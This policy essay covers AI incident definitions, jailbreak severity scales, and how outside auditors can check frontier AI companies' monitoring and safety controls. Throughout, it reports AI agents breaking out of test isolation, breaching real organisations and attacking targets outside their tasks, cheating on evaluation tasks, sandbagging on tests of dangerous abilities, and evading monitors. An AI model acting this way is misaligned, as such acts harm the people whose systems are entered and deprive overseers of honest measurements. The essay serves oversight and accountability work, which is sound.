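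In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, defined the terms "AI incident" and "AI hazard". An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident.

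The OECD's definitions separate harm that has happened from harm that could plausibly happen. This distinction would help the governments and companies that signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security in November 2026, which want to align how they classify incidents. But the OECD uses "hazard" for an event, something like a near miss, whereas safety engineers use it for a source of harm, such as compressed air. The OECD also doesn't say how probable harm must be to count as plausible, so one official could call the release of any powerful model an AI hazard, while another might wait until an agent had escaped.

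### Eight parts of a usable definition

An auditor who wants to apply a definition needs to find eight things in it:

1. The event or capability it covers
2. The harm, and the unit for counting it, such as deaths, dollars or organisations
3. The actor, for example a novice, a well-funded team or the model on its own
4. The baseline, meaning what that actor could do without the model
5. Whether the safeguards are on or off
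6. The measurement
7. The limit
8. Who may change any of this, and how

People disagree about which event even a common word like "jailbreak" refers to. Business Standard reports that Microsoft uses it for a technique that makes a model's safeguards fail. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from MLCommons, an industry group that writes AI benchmarks, defines it as user input "intended to circumvent safety constraints". A failed attack is a jailbreak under MLCommons' definition but not under Microsoft's. If a confused customer gets past the safeguards by accident, that may count as a jailbreak only under Microsoft's definition.

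A definition of AI risk should include the actor and the harm because a capable model is not necessarily dangerous. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) that testers should also ask whether attackers would adopt a model and how much damage they could do with it. When they tested the frontier models of the time as cybersecurity assistants, the models usually complied with requests but were only moderately accurate. Counting only compliance would have overestimated how much the models helped.

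Companies have not agreed on the baseline either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the baseline an open question that might benefit from common industry practice.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, is unusually clear about what its figures measure. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a model's safeguards break "within one attempt". For requests about chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures don't show what an attacker could achieve with many attempts, or what the models could do without safeguards.

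Limits are often vague. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. The question of who may revise a definition mattered when Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold.

### What is access "in unintended ways"?

The Accord's signatories promised controls against models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The phrase leaves open whether the intention that matters is that of the developer, the user who set the task, or the system's owner. Security testers routinely break into systems with the owner's permission. In explaining which cyber tasks its model Claude Fable 5 should refuse, Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful cases differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".

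An auditor could make the phrase definite in at least two ways:

- *Out-of-scope action*: an AI agent acts against a computer system that its instructions did not include, whether or not it gets in, and whether the system is real or simulated.
- *Unauthorised entry*: an AI agent gets into a real computer system without the owner's permission, whatever its instructions were.

Several cases from 2026 can be used to test a common vocabulary. In July, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking ability of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated. METR reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR thought the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation was scored.

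At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security* reports that OpenAI has since joined more than 130 companies in calling for a coordinated response to AI-enabled security threats, partly because of incidents like these.

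The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites that summer. "Probing" a site such as a Medicare portal could mean anything from loading its public pages to trying passwords at the login.

AISI, the British testing institute, tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The model completed an attack on targets outside its task, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. Those targets were simulated, but in a different AISI evaluation, which the institute disclosed in October, agents acted against real people and organisations.

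| Case | Out-of-scope action? | Unauthorised entry? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | Depends on what the instructions allowed | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents and US government sites | Yes, if the sites were outside their tasks | Only if an agent got past an access control |
| AISI's simulated runs with Astra | Yes, in 29.2% of runs | No |
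| AISI's evaluation that reached real people and organisations | Yes | Only if an agent got into a system |

Only the Hugging Face break-in clearly counts under both definitions. Anthropic's cases are hard to classify under the out-of-scope definition, because a badly configured evaluation might point a model at a real company by mistake. The model would then have stayed within its instructions but still entered the company's systems without authorisation. The unauthorised-entry definition handles this case better, but it leaves out the simulated runs, which could warn a developer before anyone gets hurt.

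The "SI control incident" that the American agencies defined in October is closer to out-of-scope action, but it covers only "significant" actions. Someone would have to decide whether an attack on a simulated company is significant.

Even when everyone agrees on what happened, the count can depend on the unit. The Hugging Face break-in could count as one incident or as about 700, one for each agent that joined. Suppose a company promises fewer than one unauthorised entry per 100,000 agent-hours, and its agents work a million hours in a month. If a similar break-in that month counts as one entry, the rate is 0.1 per 100,000 agent-hours and the company has kept its promise. If each agent counts separately, the rate is 70 per 100,000, which is 70 times the limit.

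A full definition of unauthorised entry might look like this, with the limit as an example only:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent gets into a real computer system without the owner's permission |
| Harm and unit | The owner loses control over who can read or change the system; one count per organisation, however many agents take part |
| Actor | The agent, when nobody has deliberately sent it there |
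| Baseline | None; an entry counts even if a person could have managed it with ordinary tools |
| Safeguards | Whatever was in place at the time, including during training and testing |
| Measurement | Entries that the developer's monitoring finds or that outsiders report, divided by agent-hours |
| Limit | Fewer than 1 per 100,000 agent-hours |
| Revision | By a body outside the company, in dated versions, with old cases counted again under the new wording |

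Under this definition, the Hugging Face break-in counts as one and Anthropic's cases count as three. That may seem unfair to Anthropic, since far more agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The count would need severity classes so readers could tell a brief intrusion from a large coordinated one.

The rate would also include only detected incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on the 16th, and OpenAI concluded on the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out. If Hugging Face had not noticed the break-in, the count might have stayed at zero for longer, or permanently.

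Simulated runs should be counted separately, much as the nuclear scale INES includes events that harmed nobody. A developer could report the share of test runs with an out-of-scope action, both with safeguards on and with them off. AISI's figure of 29.2% is for a model without its cyber filters, so it is weak evidence of how often a customer's copy of Astra would take such actions.

### Scoring a jailbreak

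One common scale already exists in draft. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. It covers jailbreaks that help with cyber attacks. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises people not to rely on the scale before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A rater gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

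| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | Attacks about as capable as those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber attack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort, and the attack runs automatically |
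| Ease of discovery | Needs a great deal of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure how severe the jailbreak is, and the two "ease" scores measure how likely attackers are to use it. The rater adds severity and likelihood to get a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most because it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores.

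Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak for the coding model of Larkspur, the invented company. An attacker who uses it gets everything the model could do without safeguards (3), but only against one target (0). These scores add up to a severity of 3 out of 6. A novice could run the jailbreak (3), but finding it took a great deal of computing time (0), so the likelihood is also 3 out of 6 and the total is 6 out of 12. If someone posts the method online, the discovery score rises to 3 and the total to 9, even though the model has not changed.

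The scores for a jailbreak that anyone can find and use, but that gives an attacker nothing new and works on only one target, would also add up to 6 (0 + 0 + 3 + 3). Because of the ceiling, the other scores hardly matter when the capability gain is 0. Such a jailbreak may still be harmful, but the developer should deal with it through its ordinary policies and security ratings.

Risk calculations usually multiply severity by likelihood, but adding the two scores works if each point multiplies the danger by the same amount. If each point tripled the danger, for example, three extra points would mean 27 times the danger (3 × 3 × 3), whichever scores they came from. In July 2026, Anthropic described the levels of its draft scale in roughly this way, as exponential steps, each several times more serious than the one before. Tom's Hardware finds the two documents strikingly similar. One difference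 is that Anthropic's raters could raise a result above the calculated level but never lower it.

The Forum's scale roughly resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. A published formula calculates the CVSS base score from how easily an attacker can reach and use the flaw, and how badly the flaw compromises the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data or systems. An organisation can then adjust the score for its own circumstances, because the same flaw is worse in a hospital's patient database than in an office coffee machine.

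The Forum's four scores have no such adjustment for where a model is running. In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI asked how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing the deployment context, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Microsoft's answer is to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than by the technique alone. That works well after an attack, but a developer that has just received a jailbreak report needs a rating before there are any consequences.

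Jailbreaks are also less stable than software flaws. A given version of a program either has a flaw or doesn't, but a prompt that fails once may work when someone repeats or rewords it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS and two companion methods. One, EPSS, uses data on past attacks to estimate how likely attackers are to use a flaw within the next 30 days. AI developers have much less data of this kind, so their likelihood scores will depend more on judgement.

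The biggest difference from CVSS is that the baseline moves. A rater compares a jailbreak with the tools available at the time, so a capability gain of 0 in 2028 won't mean the same as a 0 in 2026. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, Anthropic would have rated the jailbreak severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

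Measuring capability gain against other available tools makes sense for a developer deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it would be a poor basis for a safety pledge. If a rival released a model that helped anyone with cyber attacks, the capability gain from Larkspur's jailbreak could fall from 3 to 0, even though attackers could do just as much damage with Larkspur's model as before. Ratings across the industry could improve while attacks became more common. Raters should therefore include with each rating its date and the tools they used for comparison.

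Other scales can give quite different results. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that pays people to report flaws in AI models, has a public formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × fidelity)

Each input ranges from 0 to 1. The first three are the shares of vendors, models and subjects that the jailbreak works on, and fidelity measures the model's output. Suppose Larkspur's jailbreak affects one vendor out of five and one model out of ten, can't be adapted to other subjects, and has a fidelity of 1. It scores 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0 + 0.3) = 3.65 out of 10. The score rises with breadth, so jailbreaking one exceptionally dangerous model would score no higher than jailbreaking one weak model.

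Still, a public scale is useful even if its numbers are debatable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who discover jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to report them to AI companies. With a shared scale, a researcher and a company that disagree about a jailbreak can at least identify which of the four scores they dispute.

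### Three time horizons for one model

A definition can also change a test result by more than a year's worth of progress. METR publishes "time horizons" for AI models. A model's horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated.

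Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that would take a person 40 hours. It succeeds honestly in eight, fails in seven and cheats in five.

- If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds in 8 of 20 attempts, or 40%, so its horizon is shorter than 40 hours.
- If the testers discard the runs with cheating, it succeeds in 8 of 15, or 53%, so its horizon is slightly longer than 40 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it succeeds in 13 of 20, or 65%, and its horizon is longer still.

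METR's highest time horizon figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 24 times its lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. The gap is probably so wide because METR has few tasks this long. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable and did not consider the June figures robust.

The right way to count cheating depends on the question. A customer who wants to know how long an agent can work alone should treat cheating as failure, because a faked result is useless. A security team might worry more about the cheating than the tasks. But if a pledge set a capability threshold at 40 hours without saying how to count cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold under one counting method and above it under the other two, and its developer could choose which method to use.

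METR dealt with this by publishing all three figures. Gray Swan reports cheating separately, as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon scored 8%. A pledge could combine both methods, using one agreed way of counting for the threshold and reporting the model's cheating rate separately.

### Is it too early to fix definitions?

The White House discussed a framework for evaluating the cyber risks of frontier models with OpenAI and Anthropic, but doesn't plan to publish the details. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends this, arguing that there is not much to publish yet. It compares AI with aviation in the 1920s, which took decades of science and regulation to become safe. If that is right, definitions written in 2026 could commit everyone to early mistakes. The industry's Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges,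 in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), that thresholds for advanced cyber risks can be challenging to set and evaluate.

This is a good argument against fixing limits early, but a weaker one against defining events. By the column's own account, safety evaluations rely on knowledge from past mistakes. People learn more from mistakes when they record them in a comparable way. If one developer counts a break-in once and another counts it 700 times, nobody can tell whether the following year was better. A poor definition also does less damage if developers keep the underlying facts, such as the number of agents, organisations and systems involved. A later committee could then change the definition and recount the old cases.

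Companies could also game a definition. A developer could avoid out-of-scope actions by giving its agents instructions so broad that nothing lies outside them. It could lower its rate of unauthorised entries by adding thousands of hours in which agents did almost nothing.

Keeping a test secret offers some protection, since a developer can't train its model for a test it hasn't seen. The US government is asking companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, but if its criteria stay secret, the public won't know what a good result means. Gray Swan's compromise of keeping its test questions private but publishing its methods and results seems better. Testers can keep their questions private as long as the wording of the definitions they apply is public.

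Better science will not settle some disagreements, because they are about values. No experiment can determine how many deaths make a catastrophe, or how much help to attackers is acceptable in order to help defenders. Anthropic blocks some harmless security work so that fewer dangerous requests get through, and the more harmless work it blocks, the more it inconveniences honest users. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that deciding on acceptable trade-offs "requires inclusive public discourse". A scale that six companies drafted among themselves does not fully meet that standard, although the comment period helps.

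Martino Lena proposes handling such judgements without waiting for agreement. The EU's AI Office would keep a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers must make a value judgement. Developers would have to disclose what they decided at each point and on what principles, but the Office would not tell them what to decide.

One of her examples is Anthropic's decision not to give AISI access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Both decisions may be defensible, but developers currently don't have to disclose that they are making such choices. With a taxonomy, the AI Office could see which developers were consistent outliers and ask them why.

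The disclosure proposal suits questions of measurement. For example, a developer would have to disclose that it treats cheating as failure, and a reader could then ask for the figures without that rule. The proposal is less useful for setting limits, because a developer could disclose that it tolerates ten break-ins a year and continue as before. Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards while the technology moves so fast. That may be true of most thresholds, but it is less true of simple events such as unauthorised entry. Companies could agree on the wording and the unit for those now and argue about the limit later.

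## Who can audit an AI company's safety controls, and against what?

Even when a limit on break-ins by AI agents is well worded, someone has to check the company's count of them. Under the Accord, almost any outside firm could do this, and it would compare the company's controls with what the company intends them to do. Illinois will have stricter rules from 2028, including a duty to publish audit results, but auditors there will still work largely from the company's own safety framework.

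### The parts of an audit

Suppose Larkspur, the invented company whose monitor caught 40 of 100 staged break-outs, hires a firm to audit that monitor. The audit has six parts:

- *Scope* is what the auditors examine and what they leave out. They might cover the agents that write software for customers but not the ones Larkspur's researchers use.
- *Criteria* are what they compare things with, such as "staff investigate every alert within an hour".
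- *Access* is what Larkspur lets them see, for example its logs, its staff or the model itself.
- *Evidence* is what they collect, such as the records of particular alerts.
- A *finding* is their conclusion from comparing the evidence with the criteria.
- The *report* passes the findings on to people who weren't there, ideally with the scope and the limits attached.

A narrow scope can make an honest audit misleading. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways auditors can be wrong about a company even when they are right about what they examined. They might examine the safest product while the company uses a riskier one internally. The company might loosen a filter after the audit. Parts that are safe separately might be unsafe together, as when a model refuses a harmful request in one chat but helps with it once software has split it into small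 steps. Or the public product might be well guarded while the model's weights are easy to steal, and a thief could run them without any monitoring.

The researchers therefore want auditors to consider the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Such an audit is expensive, so a narrower one can be a sensible start if the report states what the audit didn't cover.

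People also use "audit" for quite different kinds of work:

| | Testing a model | Auditing a safeguard | Certifying a management system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What can the model do, and what does it tend to do? | Does the safeguard work? | Does the company organise its safety work properly? |
| Typical evidence | Results on hacking tasks | Staged break-outs, samples of alerts | Policies, records, interviews |
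| Possible finding at Larkspur | The agent breaks out in 3 of 200 runs | The monitor catches 40 of 100 break-outs | Managers review the monitor's results every month |
| What could still be wrong | The agent behaves differently in real use | Real break-outs are harder to spot than staged ones | Managers review a poor monitor and leave it as it is |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate belongs in the last column, while AIUC-1 combines a review of management with product tests. Brundage and colleagues use the term "frontier AI auditing" only for work in which outsiders with access to confidential information verify a company's safety claims and evaluate its systems and practices against standards.

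### What the Accord leaves open

The Accord's signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal. An analysis in the National Law Review, a legal publication, points out that the text contains no auditor qualifications, independence rules, test methods or reporting requirements.

Under the wording "auditor or evaluator", a company can choose between two professions. People who test AI models know how to make one misbehave, but they may not know how to trace whether managers acted on a warning. Accountants tend to be better at tracing managers' actions than at testing models. Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, argues that AI audits need both kinds of expertise and that neither automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

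A company could choose and pay its own auditor, even one that helped design the controls. PYMNTS noted that companies don't have to publish the results. A customer might hear only that an independent auditor had completed an assessment.

The December terms make the auditor's job less clear. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In September they had promised something different, an assessment of whether their controls work. An auditor that helps Larkspur monitor the agents every day can't also give an independent opinion on how well Larkspur monitors them.

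Some people calling for stricter rules could profit from them. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their methods and conflicts of interest, and independent reviews of their work. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also called for rules in November, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). Both work for firms that sell assessments, and tougher entry requirements could bring those firms work and keep out cheaper rivals. According to the summary of Sullivan's article, a credible audit market protects the public and keeps careful auditors from being undercut.

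They are still right about the gaps, since the National Law Review lists nearly the same ones. It is less critical, calling the omissions "understandable in a short voluntary agreement", and suggests that a general duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay relevant longer than detailed technical rules. That is a fair reason to leave out test methods, but a rule barring auditors from reviewing controls they helped design would not become outdated.

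### Two audits of Larkspur

Suppose two firms audit Larkspur's monitoring in the same month. Larkspur intends its staff to investigate every alert within an hour and to shut down any agent that leaves its permitted area.

The interview audit takes a week. The auditors read the monitoring policy, talk to eight employees and look at the night-shift rota. The policy is clear and the employees can explain it, so the auditors conclude that the controls are working as intended.

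For the alert audit, the auditors get the complete log of last year's alerts and draw 59 at random. They check each one against messages, timestamps and shutdown records, and find that staff handled all 59 correctly. By the 3/*p* rule for runs without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that staff mishandled fewer than about 5% of the year's alerts (3 ÷ 59 ≈ 0.05). One mishandled alert among the 59 would have raised that limit to about 8%.

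Both audits satisfy the Accord's clause, and both reports could contain the sentence "the controls are operating as intended". But the alert audit shows what employees did, while the interview audit mostly shows what they say they do. The calculation only works if the auditors choose the sample, because 59 alerts picked by Larkspur would be very little evidence about the rest.

Neither audit covers dangerous acts that raised no alert. Suppose Larkspur's agents attempted 1,000 break-outs last year and the monitor caught 40% of them, as it did in the staged tests. The monitor would have raised 400 alerts, of which staff probably would have mishandled fewer than 20. The other 600 break-outs would never have appeared in the log. In real incidents in the summer of 2026, some of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models targeted never noticed the break-ins, PYMNTS reports.

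The auditors could look for the missing 600 break-outs by reading sessions that raised no alert. If there were 6 million such sessions, one in 10,000 would contain a break-out, and a random sample of 59 would have about a 0.6% chance of including one. The auditors would have to read about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one. They could instead stage break-outs without warning the monitoring team and count how many raise an alert. This would take less work, but it would only test the kinds of break-out that the auditors think of.

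Neither audit shows that what Larkspur intends to do is enough. An agent that can copy itself to an outside server in ten minutes can finish before the hour is up.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in their reports, so that readers can distinguish, for example, a week of interviews from a year of inspections. The costs in the table are the researchers' own estimates, which they describe as very uncertain.

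| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditors could conclude | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, with filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | They found no glaring problems in the system they examined | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
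| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more; $1 million or more | A partial view inside the main models; samples of test logs; full safety cases; decision records; staff in several departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own rule for a release | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
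| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by more than one team | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it has tried to cheat | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) measures how confident auditors are in their conclusions, not how safe the company is, so auditors could reach AAL-3 and be highly confident that the company's safeguards are terrible.

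The researchers recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They concede that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some other fields' standards, because the auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if major investments began soon.

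Neither of Larkspur's two audits exactly matches a level on this scale. The interview audit relies on the company's statements, as AAL-1 does, but omits AAL-1's tests of the model. The alert audit is closer to AAL-2 because it checks records directly, but it covers only one control. A reader would need to know both the level and the scope of each audit.

An audit can also go out of date within days if the company changes a filter or gives its model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and to lapse or be downgraded when those conditions change. Things that change slowly, such as safety culture, could have a yearly review, while software would continuously check those that change fastest.

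The proposal is the most detailed one available, but its claims about what auditors can detect at each level rest largely on informed judgement. Someone could test them by planting known flaws in a company's controls and seeing which audits find them. The researchers are also not entirely disinterested, since their more than 40 co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which evaluate or certify AI systems. The paper says that co-authors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

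### What Illinois will require

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which made Illinois the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

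Illinois lawmakers settled several questions that the Accord leaves open. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

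A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is about what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost, and at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the audit requirement covers. Bad publicity may therefore matter more than the fine.

The criteria are the weaker part. Auditors will check whether a developer complies with the Act, and one of the Act's main requirements is that the developer write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to cover certain topics, including thresholds for catastrophic risk and the corresponding safeguards, but the developer chooses the thresholds. Larkspur could therefore get a clean report for following an undemanding framework. Still, anyone could read the framework alongside the audit report, and Larkspur would have to publish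 a justification for any material change to the framework.

The framework must also describe how the developer uses outsiders to evaluate catastrophic risks and how well its safeguards work, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). These evaluations are separate from the compliance audit and more likely than the audit to reveal a monitor that misses 60 of every 100 break-outs. If the first compliance audits cover all of 2028, the public may not see a report until early 2029.

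### California's bills and the embedded evaluators

California legislators considered two other approaches in 2025. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill became law that year, and the AB 1405 register was not due to open before 2027. A register would help customers identify auditors, but enrolment would not prove that an auditor is competent.

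Anthropic and OpenAI have made a voluntary promise that could go further than either bill. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Eastland (2026) noted in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that both companies had promised independent evaluation before they signed the Accord.

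An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a long time and can see decisions as managers make them. If the evaluators could examine any system and someone other than the company paid them, the arrangement might approach AAL-3. An evaluator who works on site but may not read the logs or publish criticism would add much less. Outsiders cannot judge the two pledges until they know who the evaluators are, what they may see, who pays them and what they may publish.

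### Are there enough auditors?

In December 2023 there were only a handful of reputable AI audit firms and no agreed way to test whether an AI system is dangerous, according to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023). More auditors are probably available now. When Illinois lawmakers debated SB 315 in May 2026, its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, pointed to a growing number of small specialist firms and to the large accounting firms.

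A representative of the technology industry group TechNet raised a different objection, telling a committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications (Schweikert 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Didech's answer shows that some firms are willing to do the audits, but leaves open what standard they should use. Lawmakers later clarified the auditors' qualifications and the contents of an audit, which partly answers the objection. Some of the industry supported the bill, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

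Brundage and colleagues suggest dealing with the shortage by having firms work together. A lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists in fields such as biological weapons or computer security. Many AI experts have worked for the companies or own shares in them, and banning all of them from audits might leave too few people. The researchers would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let recent employees of AI companies work on narrow technical questions if necessary.

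Some officials also question whether the available evaluators are politically neutral. Eastland reports that the Trump administration had been sceptical of the groups best suited to this work because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. An evaluator with strong views might look harder for problems, but might also exaggerate them. Evaluators could address this by announcing their tests and pass marks before they see results, and by recording their methods so that another team can repeat the work.

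### Trade secrets and payment

AI companies have good reasons to limit auditors' access. An auditor who leaked a model's weights could do more damage than the flaws the audit was meant to find, and one who works for several developers might carry secrets between them. In a company merger, a "clean team" can read confidential files but takes no part in decisions where it could misuse them. AI auditors could similarly work under restrictions, using monitored computers at the company's offices, with only a few of them seeing the most sensitive material.

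Software could eventually let auditors run tests without seeing the model's weights or showing the company their questions. The non-profit OpenMined has tried such a system with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. For now, companies and auditors must rely mostly on contracts and locked rooms. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should, like financial auditors, draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

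Secrecy is also a weaker reason to withhold results than to withhold raw data. The Illinois law lets companies redact the published report. A developer could hide how its monitor works and still report that the monitor caught 40 of 100 break-outs.

Paying auditors without compromising their independence is harder. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported much more honestly after researchers changed who chose, paid and checked them. Brundage and colleagues warn that paying the same fee whatever the result isn't enough, because the auditor may still want next year's contract. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees can count as a threat to its independence. If a firm's only clients were the Accord's six signatories and each paid the same amount, each would provide almost 17% of its fees.

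The researchers wanted to see progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. A common fund could pay auditors assigned by a third party. Illinois already plans to divide the cost of administering its law among the large developers, and the fund could collect money in the same way. Companies might object to paying for inspections of their rivals, but American nuclear operators accepted a similar arrangement when they set up their own inspection body.

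### Models that notice the test

An AI model may behave better when it recognises a test. It may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A company can also distort the results, even by accident, by training a model on the auditors' questions.

Auditors can partly guard against a company training on their test questions by keeping the questions secret, making the company promise not to train on them, and planting distinctive text in the tests that would later reveal whether it did. At AAL-2, they would also examine the model's internal workings for signs of sandbagging and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. Sandbagging would be much harder to detect at AAL-1, where auditors mostly see the model's answers. None of these methods is reliable enough to rule out sandbagging.

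The 59 alerts in the alert audit of Larkspur came from ordinary work, so the agents had no test to recognise. But the log contains only what the monitor caught. Staged break-outs can show what the monitor misses, but an agent might notice that they are staged. An auditor who uses both methods can compare the results. If the agents that Larkspur caught in ordinary work used tricks that never appeared in the staged break-outs, the 40% detection rate is probably not a good guide to real use.

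## What can make a voluntary standard binding in practice?

An auditor can report that a company has broken a safety promise but can't make the company change anything. Under the Accord, the company's own board is responsible for requiring changes. Outsiders can also apply pressure. A consumer agency can sue over a false claim, investors can sue over a misleading document, and customers can write the promise into a contract. Insurers can refuse to pay, an industry body can expel a member, and legislators can turn the promise into a legal duty.

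Statutes are currently the strongest of these ways to make a voluntary standard binding, although they mostly require companies to follow documents the companies wrote themselves. The other ways work best once someone has defined what the commitment means, which the Accord's signatories mostly haven't done.

### Twitter's security promise

The United States has no general law against breaking a public promise, but Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has often used it against companies that misled people about privacy or security. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to lie.

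Its case against Twitter went through five steps:

1. The promise. Twitter's privacy policy said the company used "administrative, physical, and electronic measures" to protect users' information from unauthorised access.
2. The failure. In early 2009 intruders twice took administrative control of Twitter. One of them used a program that guessed passwords until it found an employee's, an ordinary dictionary word in lower case. A false message from Barack Obama's account then offered his followers a chance to win $500 of petrol.
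3. The complaint. The FTC alleged that the promise was deceptive because Twitter had skipped basic precautions, such as requiring strong passwords and locking an account after several wrong guesses.
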